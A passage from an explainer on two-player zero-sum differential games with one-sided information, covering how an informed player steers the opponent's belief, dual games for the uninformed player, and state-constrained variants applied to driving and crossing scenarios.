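Some researchers have combined Aumann and Maschler's treatment of secrets with differential games, in which players steer a physical system in continuous time. In *Two-Player Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2025), one player knows its own type, which determines its costs, while the other has only a belief about it. Both see the physical state. The game is a single encounter of fixed length, so neither player can rely on later encounters to make up for a bad result.

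The informed player controls the belief by choosing at random among a few actions. If p(i) is the present probability of type i, the player can make the belief change to pₖ after action k by choosing that action, when it is of type i, with probability

λₖ × pₖ(i) / p(i)

where λₖ is the overall probability of action k. In Renault's partly revealing example, p is 1/2, λ is 1/2 for each row, and Top should raise the belief in state A to 3/4. The formula gives ½ × ¾ / ½ = 3/4, the probability with which the informed player chose Top in state A.

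*Solving Football by Exploiting Equilibrium Structure of 2p0s Differential Games* (2025) shows that the informed player never needs to choose among more actions than there are types. A driver who may be about to yield or turn has two possible types, so the driver would need at most two actions at any moment. This greatly reduces the number of strategies a computer has to search. The result relies on predictable motion, which lets the informed player control the opponent's belief precisely. If the motion or the observations are noisy, the player loses this precision and can do no better than the noise-free calculation suggests.

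The uninformed player can avoid relying on the belief by solving a second, "dual" game, in which it limits its worst result over the possible types. The uninformed player in the repeated game did much the same when it kept both of its running scores below 1/4.

*State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024) adds states that a player must never enter, with an infinite penalty for entering one. This removes the problem with averages, because no later success can make up for an infinite loss. The paper proves that these games have a value and derives equations for computing both players' strategies. But the penalty falls on the informed player, and the uninformed player tries to force it into a forbidden state. This suits a car that hides its intentions from a pursuer, but in the crossing, the planner must avoid a collision without knowing the other driver's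 type.
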